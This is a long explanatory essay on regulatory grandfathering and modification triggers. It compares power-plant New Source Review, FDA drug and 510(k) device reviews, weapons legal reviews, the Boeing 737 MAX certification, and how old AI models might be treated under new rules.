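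The first big case over a power plant concerned Wisconsin Electric, which wanted to overhaul several old coal units. In 1988 the EPA decided that the work was too extensive to be routine, and in 1990 a court largely agreed. Then, in November 1999, the Justice Department sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, over projects that went back 15 to 20 years. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) reports that the industry claimed to be stunned. Utilities said they had only replaced worn parts, such as steam tubes and turbine blades, with similar ones. The EPA said the projects had extended the plants' lives and increased their output.

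Both sides had a point. Detroit Edison planned to replace failing turbine blades with a better design that would get more electricity from the same coal. In 2000, an EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company went ahead only after agreeing not to run the plant harder than before. A strict trigger can block an improvement that would have reduced pollution per unit of electricity, but a loose one lets an owner renew the plant piece by piece and never face the standard for new plants.

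The George W. Bush administration chose a loose trigger for ending the exemption. Under an August 2003 EPA rule, replacement work would count as routine if its annual cost was no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost. An owner could have spent the price of an entire plant in five years and kept the exemption. A federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, reasoning that Congress meant the phrase "any physical change" literally. Nash and Revesz concede that looser rules encourage some useful upgrades that owners would otherwise avoid, but object that such rules discourage others, because an owner who can patch up an old plant indefinitely has less reason to replace it.

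### What the exemption did to old plants

More than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. In debates during the 1970s, Senator Howard Baker had expected most coal plants more than 20 years old to close within the next five to twenty years. The boilers' long lives do not prove that the exemption kept them running, since they may have been more durable than anyone thought.

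To isolate the effect, Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to NSR. They made use of the rules reaching boilers of different sizes and uses at different times, and compiled state sulfur rules since 1970 to separate their effect from that of the federal exemption. The final version of the study, *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. That implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates held for 20 years, 72% of the boilers would survive instead of 44%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. The team estimates that the extra sulfur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

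Bushnell and Wolfram looked for the same effect in retirements between 1981 and 2002, and at first seemed to find the opposite. Exemptions should be most valuable where the rules for new plants are strictest, yet plants in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to close as similar plants elsewhere. But a plant in a failing county was much less likely to close if most of the state's other counties were failing too, so that its owner could not easily build a replacement under lighter rules nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because places with strict air rules also tend to have busy economies and many other features that affect power plants.

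Keeping old boilers in use longer does not necessarily increase total pollution, but in one simulation, exempting them did. In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled an owner who decides each year whether to replace a boiler, what fuel the new one should burn and whether to add a scrubber. Heutel fitted the model to records of about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, then simulated ending the exemption in 1985, when it covered 87% of the boilers. Owners in the simulation replaced 350 additional boilers almost at once, and by 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions were 60% lower than in the simulation of the actual law.

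Heutel also simulated keeping the exemption while making the standard for new boilers 10% stricter. As Stavins's theory predicts, owners replaced fewer boilers. But emissions fell by 10%, because the replacements that no longer happened would mostly have burned coal. The simulation therefore did not produce the worst outcome in the worked example, where a rule for new boilers leaves the air dirtier than no rule. An older study that Stavins cites found that regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22%, but it found no clear effect of age on emissions. The evidence is fairly strong that exemptions kept old plants open and that regulating those plants directly would have cut pollution. There is much less evidence that the law made the air dirtier than it would have been without the law.

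Utilities had a different complaint, that fear of triggering NSR kept them from maintaining their plants. Bushnell and Wolfram tested this using the 1999 lawsuits, comparing plants without scrubbers to plants that already had them and so faced little risk from a review. From 1998 to 2002, capital spending fell more at the plants without scrubbers, but their fuel efficiency did not get measurably worse over those few years. A later version of the study, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found no discernible effect on emissions either.

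Richard Revesz, a law professor who worked on several of these studies, and the lawyer Jack Lienke call the exemption the law's "tragic flaw". In The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), they say it has hampered the EPA for more than four decades and gravely harmed public health. A legal scholar who admired their book questioned their account of why Congress chose the exemption, and doubted that regulating old plants as they wished would have worked. That doubt is reasonable for 1970, when few utilities had any experience with scrubbers and a universal mandate would have met fierce resistance. It is weaker for later decades. In 1990 Congress put old and new plants under a single limit on total sulfur emissions, with tradable permits, so it could clearly regulate old plants by then.

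### The rules in late 2026

The exemption survives, and companies can now avoid its modification trigger more easily. *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which a federal appeals court decided on July 28, 2026, sets out the current test. A company first determines whether a project would itself cause a significant increase in emissions. If so, it determines whether emissions from the whole site would still rise significantly after counting other recent changes there. The project needs a permit only if both increases would be significant.

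The dispute was over the first step. Suppose a company installs turbines that emit 500 tons a year and closes a boiler that emitted 600. The EPA used to count only the 500 tons in the first step, so the company had to go on to the second, which accepts reductions only if they are creditable and happen at about the same time as the increase. Since 2020, EPA rules have let the company subtract the 600 tons in the first step and skip the second. Environmental groups objected that companies would bundle unrelated work into one "project" so that reductions would offset increases. Owners can gain from bundling when they have reductions to claim, just as they can gain from splitting a repair into small jobs when they have increases to hide. The court upheld the rule, reasoning that a project that does not raise emissions cannot be a modification.

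The TVA's Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee, one of the plants in the case, shows what can go wrong. The TVA is building two gas turbines there without an NSR permit, relying on emission reductions that are due later. Until those reductions arrive, the turbines and the old coal units can run side by side. ENR's *EPA Rolls Back Pollutant Rules for Mercury and Air Toxins* reports that in February 2026 the TVA's board voted to keep Cumberland, which dates from 1973, open beyond its planned closure in 2028. The board also voted to keep open Kingston, a coal plant built in 1955. A company that avoids review by promising to close a unit has not reduced pollution until it closes the unit. *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (Guillén 2026) reports that the court left room for challenges to particular projects, and a project whose promised reductions keep being postponed would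 be an obvious candidate.

Getting the test wrong can still be expensive. The law firm Sidley published *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) alongside an account of a February judgment against DTE Energy, Detroit Edison's parent company, and its affiliates. The court found that they had broken the NSR rules at a plant that makes coke, a fuel for steelmaking. It imposed a $100 million penalty and ordered the plant to get a permit, which may require new pollution controls.

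Congress may narrow the trigger further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the full House in April 2026, would generally count a change as a modification only if it raised a plant's maximum hourly emissions above the highest rate achievable in the previous ten years. For example, a worn boiler might emit one ton an hour and break down so often that it runs only 5,000 hours a year. If a thorough repair let it run 7,000 hours, its yearly emissions would rise by 40%, but the repair would not count as a modification because the hourly rate would be unchanged. The bill would also exempt most work meant to improve reliability, which includes almost any repair that keeps an old plant running.

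Other federal rules do cover old plants, but several have become weaker this year. In September the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on carbon emissions from power plants, including the guidelines for existing coal plants and the carbon-capture standard for coal plants that undertake a large modification (EPA, 2026). The agency said that the technology was not available at the necessary scale and pace, and that the rules would have closed many plants early. A separate rule reversed the 2024 tightening of limits on toxic pollutants from coal and oil plants and left the 2012 standards in place (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026).

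### Medicines called back for judgment

American drug law also began with an exemption. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. The following year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Drugs already on the market were exempt as long as their labels kept the same claims about their use.

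In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The law again exempted some old drugs, but only those that had never needed FDA clearance and whose makers left them unchanged. The thousands of products that the FDA had cleared as safe between 1938 and 1962 were exempt for only two years, after which the agency had to withdraw any that lacked evidence of effectiveness.

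The FDA could not examine so many drugs by itself, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences. Thirty expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 products and rated about 16,000 treatment claims on a scale from effective to ineffective. The FDA then turned the ratings into binding decisions through a programme called Drug Efficacy Study Implementation. A company whose product got a poor rating had to produce proper studies or lose the product's approval. The agency also applied each decision to identical, related and similar products, so a copy could not lawfully stay on the market after the original lost its approval.

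One of the popular drugs that failed was Panalba, a mixture of two antibiotics. The experts concluded that it worked no better than one of its ingredients alone, and it went off the market in 1970 after its maker, Upjohn, fought the decision in court and lost. By 1984 the FDA had found that 2,225 of 3,443 products, which doctors had prescribed for decades, were effective and that 1,051, nearly a third, were not. It had yet to decide on the other 167.

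Companies tried to stop the review with procedural demands, but the Supreme Court largely settled the matter in a group of cases decided in June 1973. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, it allowed the FDA to refuse a full hearing to a company that had no well-controlled study to offer. The agency could never have finished the review if it had been required to hold thousands of hearings. Hynson itself had produced enough evidence to earn a hearing, so the FDA could not refuse hearings at will. *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals* and *Ciba v. Weinberger* confirmed that the FDA could decide whether a product counted as a "new drug", so the question did not have to go to a trial court in every dispute. In *USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger*, the Court refused to extend the 1962 exemption to drugs that had previously had FDA clearance, even if experts had since come to regard them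 as safe.

But the review was slow. A federal court ruled in 1972 that the FDA had delayed unlawfully and gave it a timetable, and a few products stayed on sale for decades while their makers waited for hearings. The review also missed many older drugs that had never gone through the FDA. In 1983 a company began selling E-Ferol, an intravenous form of vitamin E for premature babies, without approval, reasoning that it resembled vitamin products already in use. About 40 infants died. When the FDA began a new campaign in 2006, it estimated that several thousand unapproved prescription drugs remained on the market, although it believed few if any qualified for the old exemptions.

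Removing unapproved old medicines had costs too. People had taken colchicine for gout for centuries, and American companies sold it without approval for about nine cents a tablet. One company ran the necessary trials, won approval in 2009 and received a period of exclusive rights as a reward. The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market, and the price rose more than fiftyfold, to almost $5. Patients did get a better-tested drug with clearer dosing advice.

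The two histories differ most in who had to act to end the exemption. An old power plant kept its status until the government noticed a modification and proved its case, often many years later. For most of the medicines, the exemption expired on a date set by statute, and the company had to supply evidence to keep selling the drug. Medicines were also easier to remove, because a patient can often switch to another pill, whereas a region that closes a large power plant needs something to replace it. But the drugs not covered by the two-year deadline stayed on sale longest, because their exemption, much like that of old power plants, lasted until the government acted.

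### Old AI models

Revesz and Lienke warned in Power Magazine that the problem of grandfathering would recur in other areas of regulation. Artificial intelligence is one of them, but how well the comparison works depends on how a developer released its model.

Many companies run a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. A regulator can order a company to stop offering such a hosted model, as it can with a medicine, and the recall is easier because customers have no copies. The company can also add new safeguards without touching its customers' machines. A legislature could copy the 1962 drug law by giving existing hosted models a fixed period to pass the test for new ones. The EU's AI Act similarly gives older general-purpose models extra time but no permanent exemption.

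Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody can then recall the copies. A law forbidding large companies to host or distribute such a model would reduce its use, but the model would still be exempt in practice, and for longer than any coal plant, because a file does not wear out. Any review that might lead to a model's withdrawal therefore has to happen before its weights are published.

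Shavell's distinction between lasting and repeated precautions is useful for hosted models. Training is a large investment that is expensive to redo, so there is a case for excusing old models from rules about training. But filtering dangerous requests, checking who the customers are and watching for misuse are repeated precautions, like inspecting tanks. A developer can take them about as easily for a model from 2024 as for one from 2026, so a model's age is a poor reason to excuse it from rules that require them.

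New power plants are usually cleaner than old ones, so anything that keeps the old ones running tends to do harm. The comparison with AI fails here because new models are usually more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous, though they may also have better safeguards, as OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra and its predecessor suggest. A strict rule for new models that keeps customers on old ones could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether the new models' added capability matters more than their better safeguards.

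Hosted models are also retired much sooner than boilers, because customers move to better ones and developers need the computers for other work. An exemption for a particular model may therefore lapse within a few years, and a review as slow as the FDA's would mostly cover models no longer in use. The exemption becomes dangerous if it passes from an old model to an updated version under the same name, much as a utility could replace a boiler part by part and still call it old.

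## When a changed system counts as new: weapons reviews and aircraft

The long dispute over boiler repairs was about a modification trigger, the test for when a changed product needs a new review. Such a test can fail by requiring review of trivial changes, or by exempting changes that matter only when added together.

Suppose the maker of an armed drone updates its software weekly, each time rewriting 2% of the code, chosen at random. A full review takes two months. If every update needed one, a year's updates would occupy the reviewers for more than eight years, and the maker would stop fixing minor faults. If only updates that rewrote more than 5% of the code needed a review, no update would be reviewed, yet after a year about 65% of the original code would be gone. Another rule would count all the code changed since the last full review and require a new review once the total passed 25%.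 The 15th update would trigger it, so the drone would get about three reviews a year.

Lines of code are a crude measure of change, because altering one number can matter more than rewriting half the program. Armed forces and aviation regulators have tried other ways to define which changes matter.

### Which weapons count as new

The main international rule on checking weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). The duty begins at the design stage, and a state that buys a finished weapon must do its own check. According to the ICRC, reviewers must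 consider how the armed forces expect to use the weapon as well as its design. An explosive that is lawful against a tank in a desert may be unlawful in a crowded town.

Article 36 is barely five lines long, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, and does not define "new". *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the ICRC's advice to governments, interprets the word broadly. It counts a weapon as new to a state that is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. An existing weapon needs a review if a modification alters its function, as does a weapon that has changed since passing an earlier review. A state should also review an unchanged weapon again after joining a treaty that might make the weapon unlawful, which limits grandfathering.

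The guide does not settle how large a modification must be to require a review. A longer-lasting battery does not change a drone's function, but it may let the drone hunt for targets over a much wider area. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, describes the duty as applying before a state develops, purchases or modifies any new weapon. Read literally, that would cover the battery and every software patch. On a common reading among military lawyers, a weapon that was in service before its owner joined the Protocol is not new, so a modification may be the only thing that triggers a review of it.

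The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and its Air Force has long reviewed modified weapons as well as new ones. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, also requires a legal review before the armed forces acquire or modify such a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) examines, among other questions, whether customary law obliges countries outside the treaty to review their weapons.

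The vast majority of states have accepted the duty by joining the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New weapons*. But the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reports that only a few countries are known to have set up formal review mechanisms. Others may hold reviews in private, since Article 36 does not require states to publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a state has reviewed an upgrade, or how many upgrades it has decided were too small to review.

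### Weapons that change after the review

A reviewer can learn a good deal about other rifles of the same model by examining one. Software is harder to review because a single update can change every drone in a fleet overnight. If the software also keeps learning in the field, the weapon changes without anyone deciding to modify it, so there is no obvious time for a new review.

An army can avoid this by switching off learning in the field and treating each retrained version as a modification. Reviewers then have a definite version to test, but the weapon cannot adapt to an enemy's new decoys until the next version passes review. The army could instead approve limits on the weapon's behaviour in advance and let it learn within them. This lets the weapon adapt faster, but it works only if the reviewers foresee what the weapon might learn and can enforce the limits.

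A program can also become unsafe without changing. If an enemy repaints its green trucks, a program trained to recognise them may start to mistake civilian vehicles for enemy ones. The Department of Defense therefore requires the armed forces to monitor both a weapon's design and its surroundings for changes that call for more testing.

The directive also sets rules for retesting software. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that any further changes have not degraded critical safety features, and they must look for new "operating states". Suppose a drone has three states: searching, tracking and attacking. An update that makes it track more accurately may need only the standard checks. Adding a fourth state, in which the drone guards an area by itself, could require additional tests of that state. An update that lets the drone go from tracking to attacking after it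 loses radio contact adds no new state but changes the rules for moving between states, which may require retesting the whole system.

Sorting updates by what they do instead of by how much code they touch is sensible, but the directive does not specify which version testers should use as the baseline for safety features. If they always use the previous version, losses too small to measure in any one update could add up, as with the 100 dangerous tasks.

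### Approved weapons and their variants

Retesting is separate from the directive's main safeguard, a review by senior Pentagon officials of weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need".

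Several kinds of weapon are exempt because of how the armed forces intend to use them. These include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects, and operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed craft. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming, are also exempt. So are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

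A weapon's age or name does not exempt it from the review. If engineers make an ordinary weapon autonomous, it needs senior approval unless its intended use is exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the exempt categories, even if nobody has altered it.

A variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs fresh approval, before development and again before fielding, if any of the following differs so substantially that the variant falls outside what the senior officials approved:

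- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which it is meant to operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

The last item is unusual because the enemy makes the change.

The wording also gives some protection against baseline drift, because the baseline stays fixed until the next senior review. Suppose senior officials approve version 1 of a drone, and staff decide that versions 2 to 5 are close enough for that approval to cover them. Version 6 must still be compared with version 1, because senior officials never approved the others. The directive does not define "substantially", however, and this is its weak point. The Department of Defense requires officials to document a decision that a weapon belongs to an exempt category, but not a decision that an earlier approval covers a variant. A working group can advise on whether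 a weapon needs the review, but only if one of the services or agencies asks.

Little is known about how the Pentagon has applied these rules. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, quoted a statement implying that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, but found later statements more ambiguous. When Vincent (2023), in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, asked which systems had been reviewed, an official declined to comment on any. If no weapon has had to go through the review, the reason may be that nobody has proposed one of the relevant kind or that staff read the exemptions generously, and outsiders cannot tell which.

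These rules date from January 2023, and President Trump has since ordered a rewrite. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year to keep pace with AI. CSIS describes this as tying the directive to "a moving technological baseline". Annual revision makes sense for a fast-changing technology, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that an AI policy can be outdated within six months. But revising the rules every year doesn't mean re-examining the weapons every year, and a revision could loosen the definition of a substantial change as easily as tighten it. The Senate's defence bill would put some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous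 weapons to Congress.

CSIS also wants the directive to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close a gap in any trigger that applies to one weapon at a time. An army could connect an approved missile to new programs that find and rank targets, and the combination might need far less human judgement even though the missile itself had not changed.

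### Existing weapons in the UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons have produced a definition that could cover existing weapons, but no binding rule. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of governmental experts that conducts the talks (the GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition depends on what a weapon can do, not when it was built, so it could cover an old missile system as easily as a new drone. The experts agreed on the wording provisionally and did not settle what kind of instrument it would go into.

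In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed a later draft as capturing much of the substance of the discussions. Turkey's delegate was more guarded, saying in a statement recorded by the United Nations that the draft's references to human judgement created no standards beyond existing law and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

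The UN talks on autonomous weapons operate by consensus among the 128 countries that have ratified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so any one of them can block a deal. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating rules at once. Until there is an accord, existing autonomous weapons and their upgrades remain subject only to national policies and the general law of war, including Article 36 for states that have accepted it.

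Delay also makes it more likely that any eventual treaty will exempt existing weapons. Activists say drones have already chosen and struck targets independently in a few conflicts, although no army has yet deployed them widely. Two more years will add to the number of these weapons, and governments that own them will have the same reasons as the owners of old power plants to ask for an exemption. According to ABC News, Pope Leo XIV and many campaigners want action before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

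### An airliner on a 1967 certificate

Civil aviation has much more detailed rules than the law of war for when a modified system counts as new, and the failure of those rules is much more publicly documented. Before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft, the regulator must issue a type certificate, which approves the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued one for the Boeing 737 in December 1967. Boeing has used amendments to that certificate for every later model, including the 737 MAX 8, which the FAA approved in March 2017. The MAX 8 is 39.5 metres long, compared with about 29 metres for the first 737, and has different wings and much larger engines.

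The FAA adopted its changed product rule in 2000, partly because makers had been able to keep building new versions to old standards. In principle, a changed aircraft must meet the safety standards in force when the maker applies to change it. The maker can keep to older standards if:

- the change is not "significant"
- the standard concerns a part of the aircraft that the change does not affect
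- meeting the newer standard would add little safety or would be impractical

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier relevant changes, so the rule covers small changes that add up. The aircraft needs a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

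The FAA treated the MAX as a significant change and applied recent standards to much of it, but allowed exceptions, including one for the system that warns pilots of faults. Newer airliners have a central display that sorts warnings by urgency. In 2014 the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fully meeting the modern standard would be impractical on the 737, so the MAX kept an older arrangement.

### The function that grew

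Boeing mounted the MAX's engines further forward and higher than those of earlier 737s. When the plane's nose was already pointing steeply upwards, the new engines made it too easy for a pilot to raise the nose further. Boeing corrected this with a flight-control function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

In the first design, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was also under a strong g-force, as in a tight turn. MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. When Boeing's engineers assessed the hazard, they assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction.

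In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speeds. Boeing removed the g-force condition and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. MCAS could also activate again after a pause, so a persistent fault could move the tail repeatedly. It still relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing, although the aircraft had two.

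The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing this change to the FAA. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not, so their judgement of the first MCAS in effect served as approval for a much more powerful version.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX more than 20 times before the plane crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, activate only once each time the angle became too steep, and never push the nose down harder than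 the pilot could pull it up.

### What investigators found and Congress changed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function in its certification documents. Reviewers looked at changed parts and could miss how those parts affected one another and the pilots. The panel recommended revising the rules for changed products so that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

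The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, showed why Boeing preferred a small change. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function, because calling it new could lead to more certification work and training. A manufacturer can easily avoid a rule triggered by new functions if it also decides which functions to call new.

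A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires aircraft makers to give the FAA details of any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and to report later design changes that would make those details materially wrong. If that duty had existed in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the fourfold increase. Congress also told the FAA to work with foreign regulators on a changed-product rule that considers the whole aircraft.

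A further provision barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting after December 2022. Two more MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting approval when the deadline came, and Congress lifted it for them. In return, it required extra safety features on these models and, later, on MAX aircraft already in service. Pilots benefit from similar cockpits across a fleet, and the new features address some of the problems involved in the crashes, but the exemption let new models keep the old alerting system that the deadline was meant to end.

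### Why regulators allow derivatives

A good argument for derivative certification, the approval of a new model as a change to an old one, is that millions of flights reveal faults that no test programme would find. A maker that keeps a proven wing or hydraulic system benefits from that experience. The generation of 737s before the MAX had one of the best safety records of any airliner. Airbus also put new engines on an old design, the A320 of the 1980s, without a series of accidents like the MAX's.

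A stricter trigger could also delay improvements. If fitting more efficient engines meant certifying the whole aircraft from scratch, makers might keep selling the older version, much as owners of coal plants put off upgrades that might count as a "major modification". Airlines may also need separate training, spare parts and maintenance for a new type.

It is also unclear whether a new certificate would have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. MCAS was a new feature, and a brand-new aircraft could have had the same badly assessed function. But derivative certification gave Boeing a strong reason to play down MCAS and encouraged reviewers to examine the MAX in pieces. Experience with earlier 737s provided good evidence about the parts Boeing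 had kept but none about MCAS, which those aircraft did not have.

### Four kinds of trigger

The rules for weapons and aircraft draw on four kinds of modification trigger, often in combination.

| A changed system is new if… | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| the change is large | An update rewrites more than 5% of a drone's code | A small edit with a large effect |
| it has a different function | An ordinary weapon becomes able to select its own targets | An existing function that becomes more powerful |
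| it has a different use | A drone approved for use at sea goes to a city | Greater power in the same use |
| changes since the last full review add up | Updates have together rewritten more than 25% of the code | A single dangerous change below the limit |

Whether the 2016 expansion of MCAS would have counted as a new system depends on what triggers a review. A trigger based on the amount of rewritten code might have missed it, since raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees can take very little code. A trigger based on how far MCAS could move the tail would have caught it easily. If the trigger were a change in function, Boeing could have argued that the function was the same, because MCAS still pushed the nose down when the wing's angle was too steep. A trigger based on use would have been harder to avoid, because MCAS now operated in low-speed flight, where the original version had not.

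The size of a change is therefore a useful test if regulators measure its effect instead of the effort that went into it. Tests of function and use suit products with a definite job, such as an airliner or an anti-missile gun. They are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, which people put to new uses every day even when the developer changes nothing.

Only the last kind of trigger deals directly with small steps, and it requires a record of every change, including those too minor to review. Its success also depends on how reviewers judge the system at the full review. In the drone example, each review restarts the count at zero. If reviewers ask only whether the drone is acceptably close to the version they last reviewed, the baseline moves by about 26% of the code each time, and the drift continues in larger steps. To stop the drift, they have to judge the drone as if they had never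 seen an earlier version.

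## Approval by resemblance: the record of medical devices

The FDA lets most of the medical devices it reviews onto the American market because they resemble devices already there, without making a judgement of that kind. The procedure is called 510(k), after the section of the law that contains it. In fiscal year 2013 the agency granted 2,895 of these clearances and only 44 approvals under the stricter alternative. The procedure is now fifty years old, so there has been time to observe the effects of chains of comparison.

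### How an exemption became the main route

The Medical Device Amendments of May 28, 1976, sort devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). A Class III device needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. New types of device start in Class III.

Devices already on sale could stay on the market while the FDA classified them. That would have given their makers an advantage over newcomers with nearly identical products, so Congress in effect extended grandfathering to lookalikes by letting a newcomer sell on the same terms if its device was "substantially equivalent" to an old one. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) recounts that Congress expected this arrangement to be minor and temporary, because the FDA would soon classify the old devices and write performance standards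 for the moderate-risk ones. The classification took 14 years, and the agency wrote very few standards.

Meanwhile, the FDA had begun to clear devices for resembling others that had themselves been cleared by resemblance, a practice known as piggybacking. By 1989 it feared that a court would stop this, and it asked Congress for help. Congress wrote the practice into law in 1990, and companies no longer had to trace their products back to a device from 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) quotes a House report predicting that the safety standard would "evolve slowly as the prevailing level on the market changes". Congress thus chose a rolling baseline deliberately, so that new devices would not have to be compared with obsolete ones.

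### The test, step by step

A company must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a device, and it must name at least one predicate, which is the device law's term for a reference system. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guidance document, sets out what the agency's staff then have to decide:

1. Is the predicate valid? It can be a device sold before the 1976 law, one that the FDA has moved out of Class III, or one that itself came through 510(k).
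2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, the new device passes.
4. If the materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If it does, the new device fails.
5. If it does not, do the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? The FDA can demand clinical data here but often accepts laboratory tests.

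Every device that passes becomes a valid predicate for the next one, so the comparisons form a chain. If each device is at least as safe as the one before, the last must be at least as safe as the first, which is more than the 10% rule for AI models could guarantee. But the first device may never have been assessed, and small losses of safety are hard to detect.

Suppose 3% of patients need a repeat operation within five years of getting an implant, and each new generation of the implant raises that rate by half a percentage point. By conventional statistical standards, a trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to detect one such increase. After seven generations the rate is 6.5%, and a trial comparing the newest implant with the original, which the 510(k) test doesn't require, would need fewer than 600 patients in each group.

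The company also chooses the predicate, which need not be the best product or even a current one. The Institute of Medicine cites an FDA estimate that 29% of cleared devices had never reached the market or had left it, and all of these could still serve as predicates. A company can cite several predicates at once. At one time it could openly use a "split" predicate, citing one device for its intended use and another for its technology. An internal FDA analysis found more reports of harm, on average, for devices with more than five predicates. When the agency proposed restricting split predicates, manufacturers replied that this would discourage innovation.

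"Intended use" can also be read broadly, because a new device can have different "indications", such as a different group of patients, and still count as having the same intended use. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reviews criticism that loose readings of the two terms have let the FDA clear greatly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

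Devices can also drift between clearances. A company needs a new clearance only for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The company largely decides for itself when a series of small changes has reached that point. The Institute of Medicine warned that the product on sale might therefore differ significantly from the one the FDA had cleared.

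### A hip with 95 ancestors

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a hip implant called the ASR, in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. Wear between the two surfaces released tiny metal particles into patients' bodies. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ASR's predicates in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* and found 95 different devices. The FDA had never assessed many of these for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because patients did badly.

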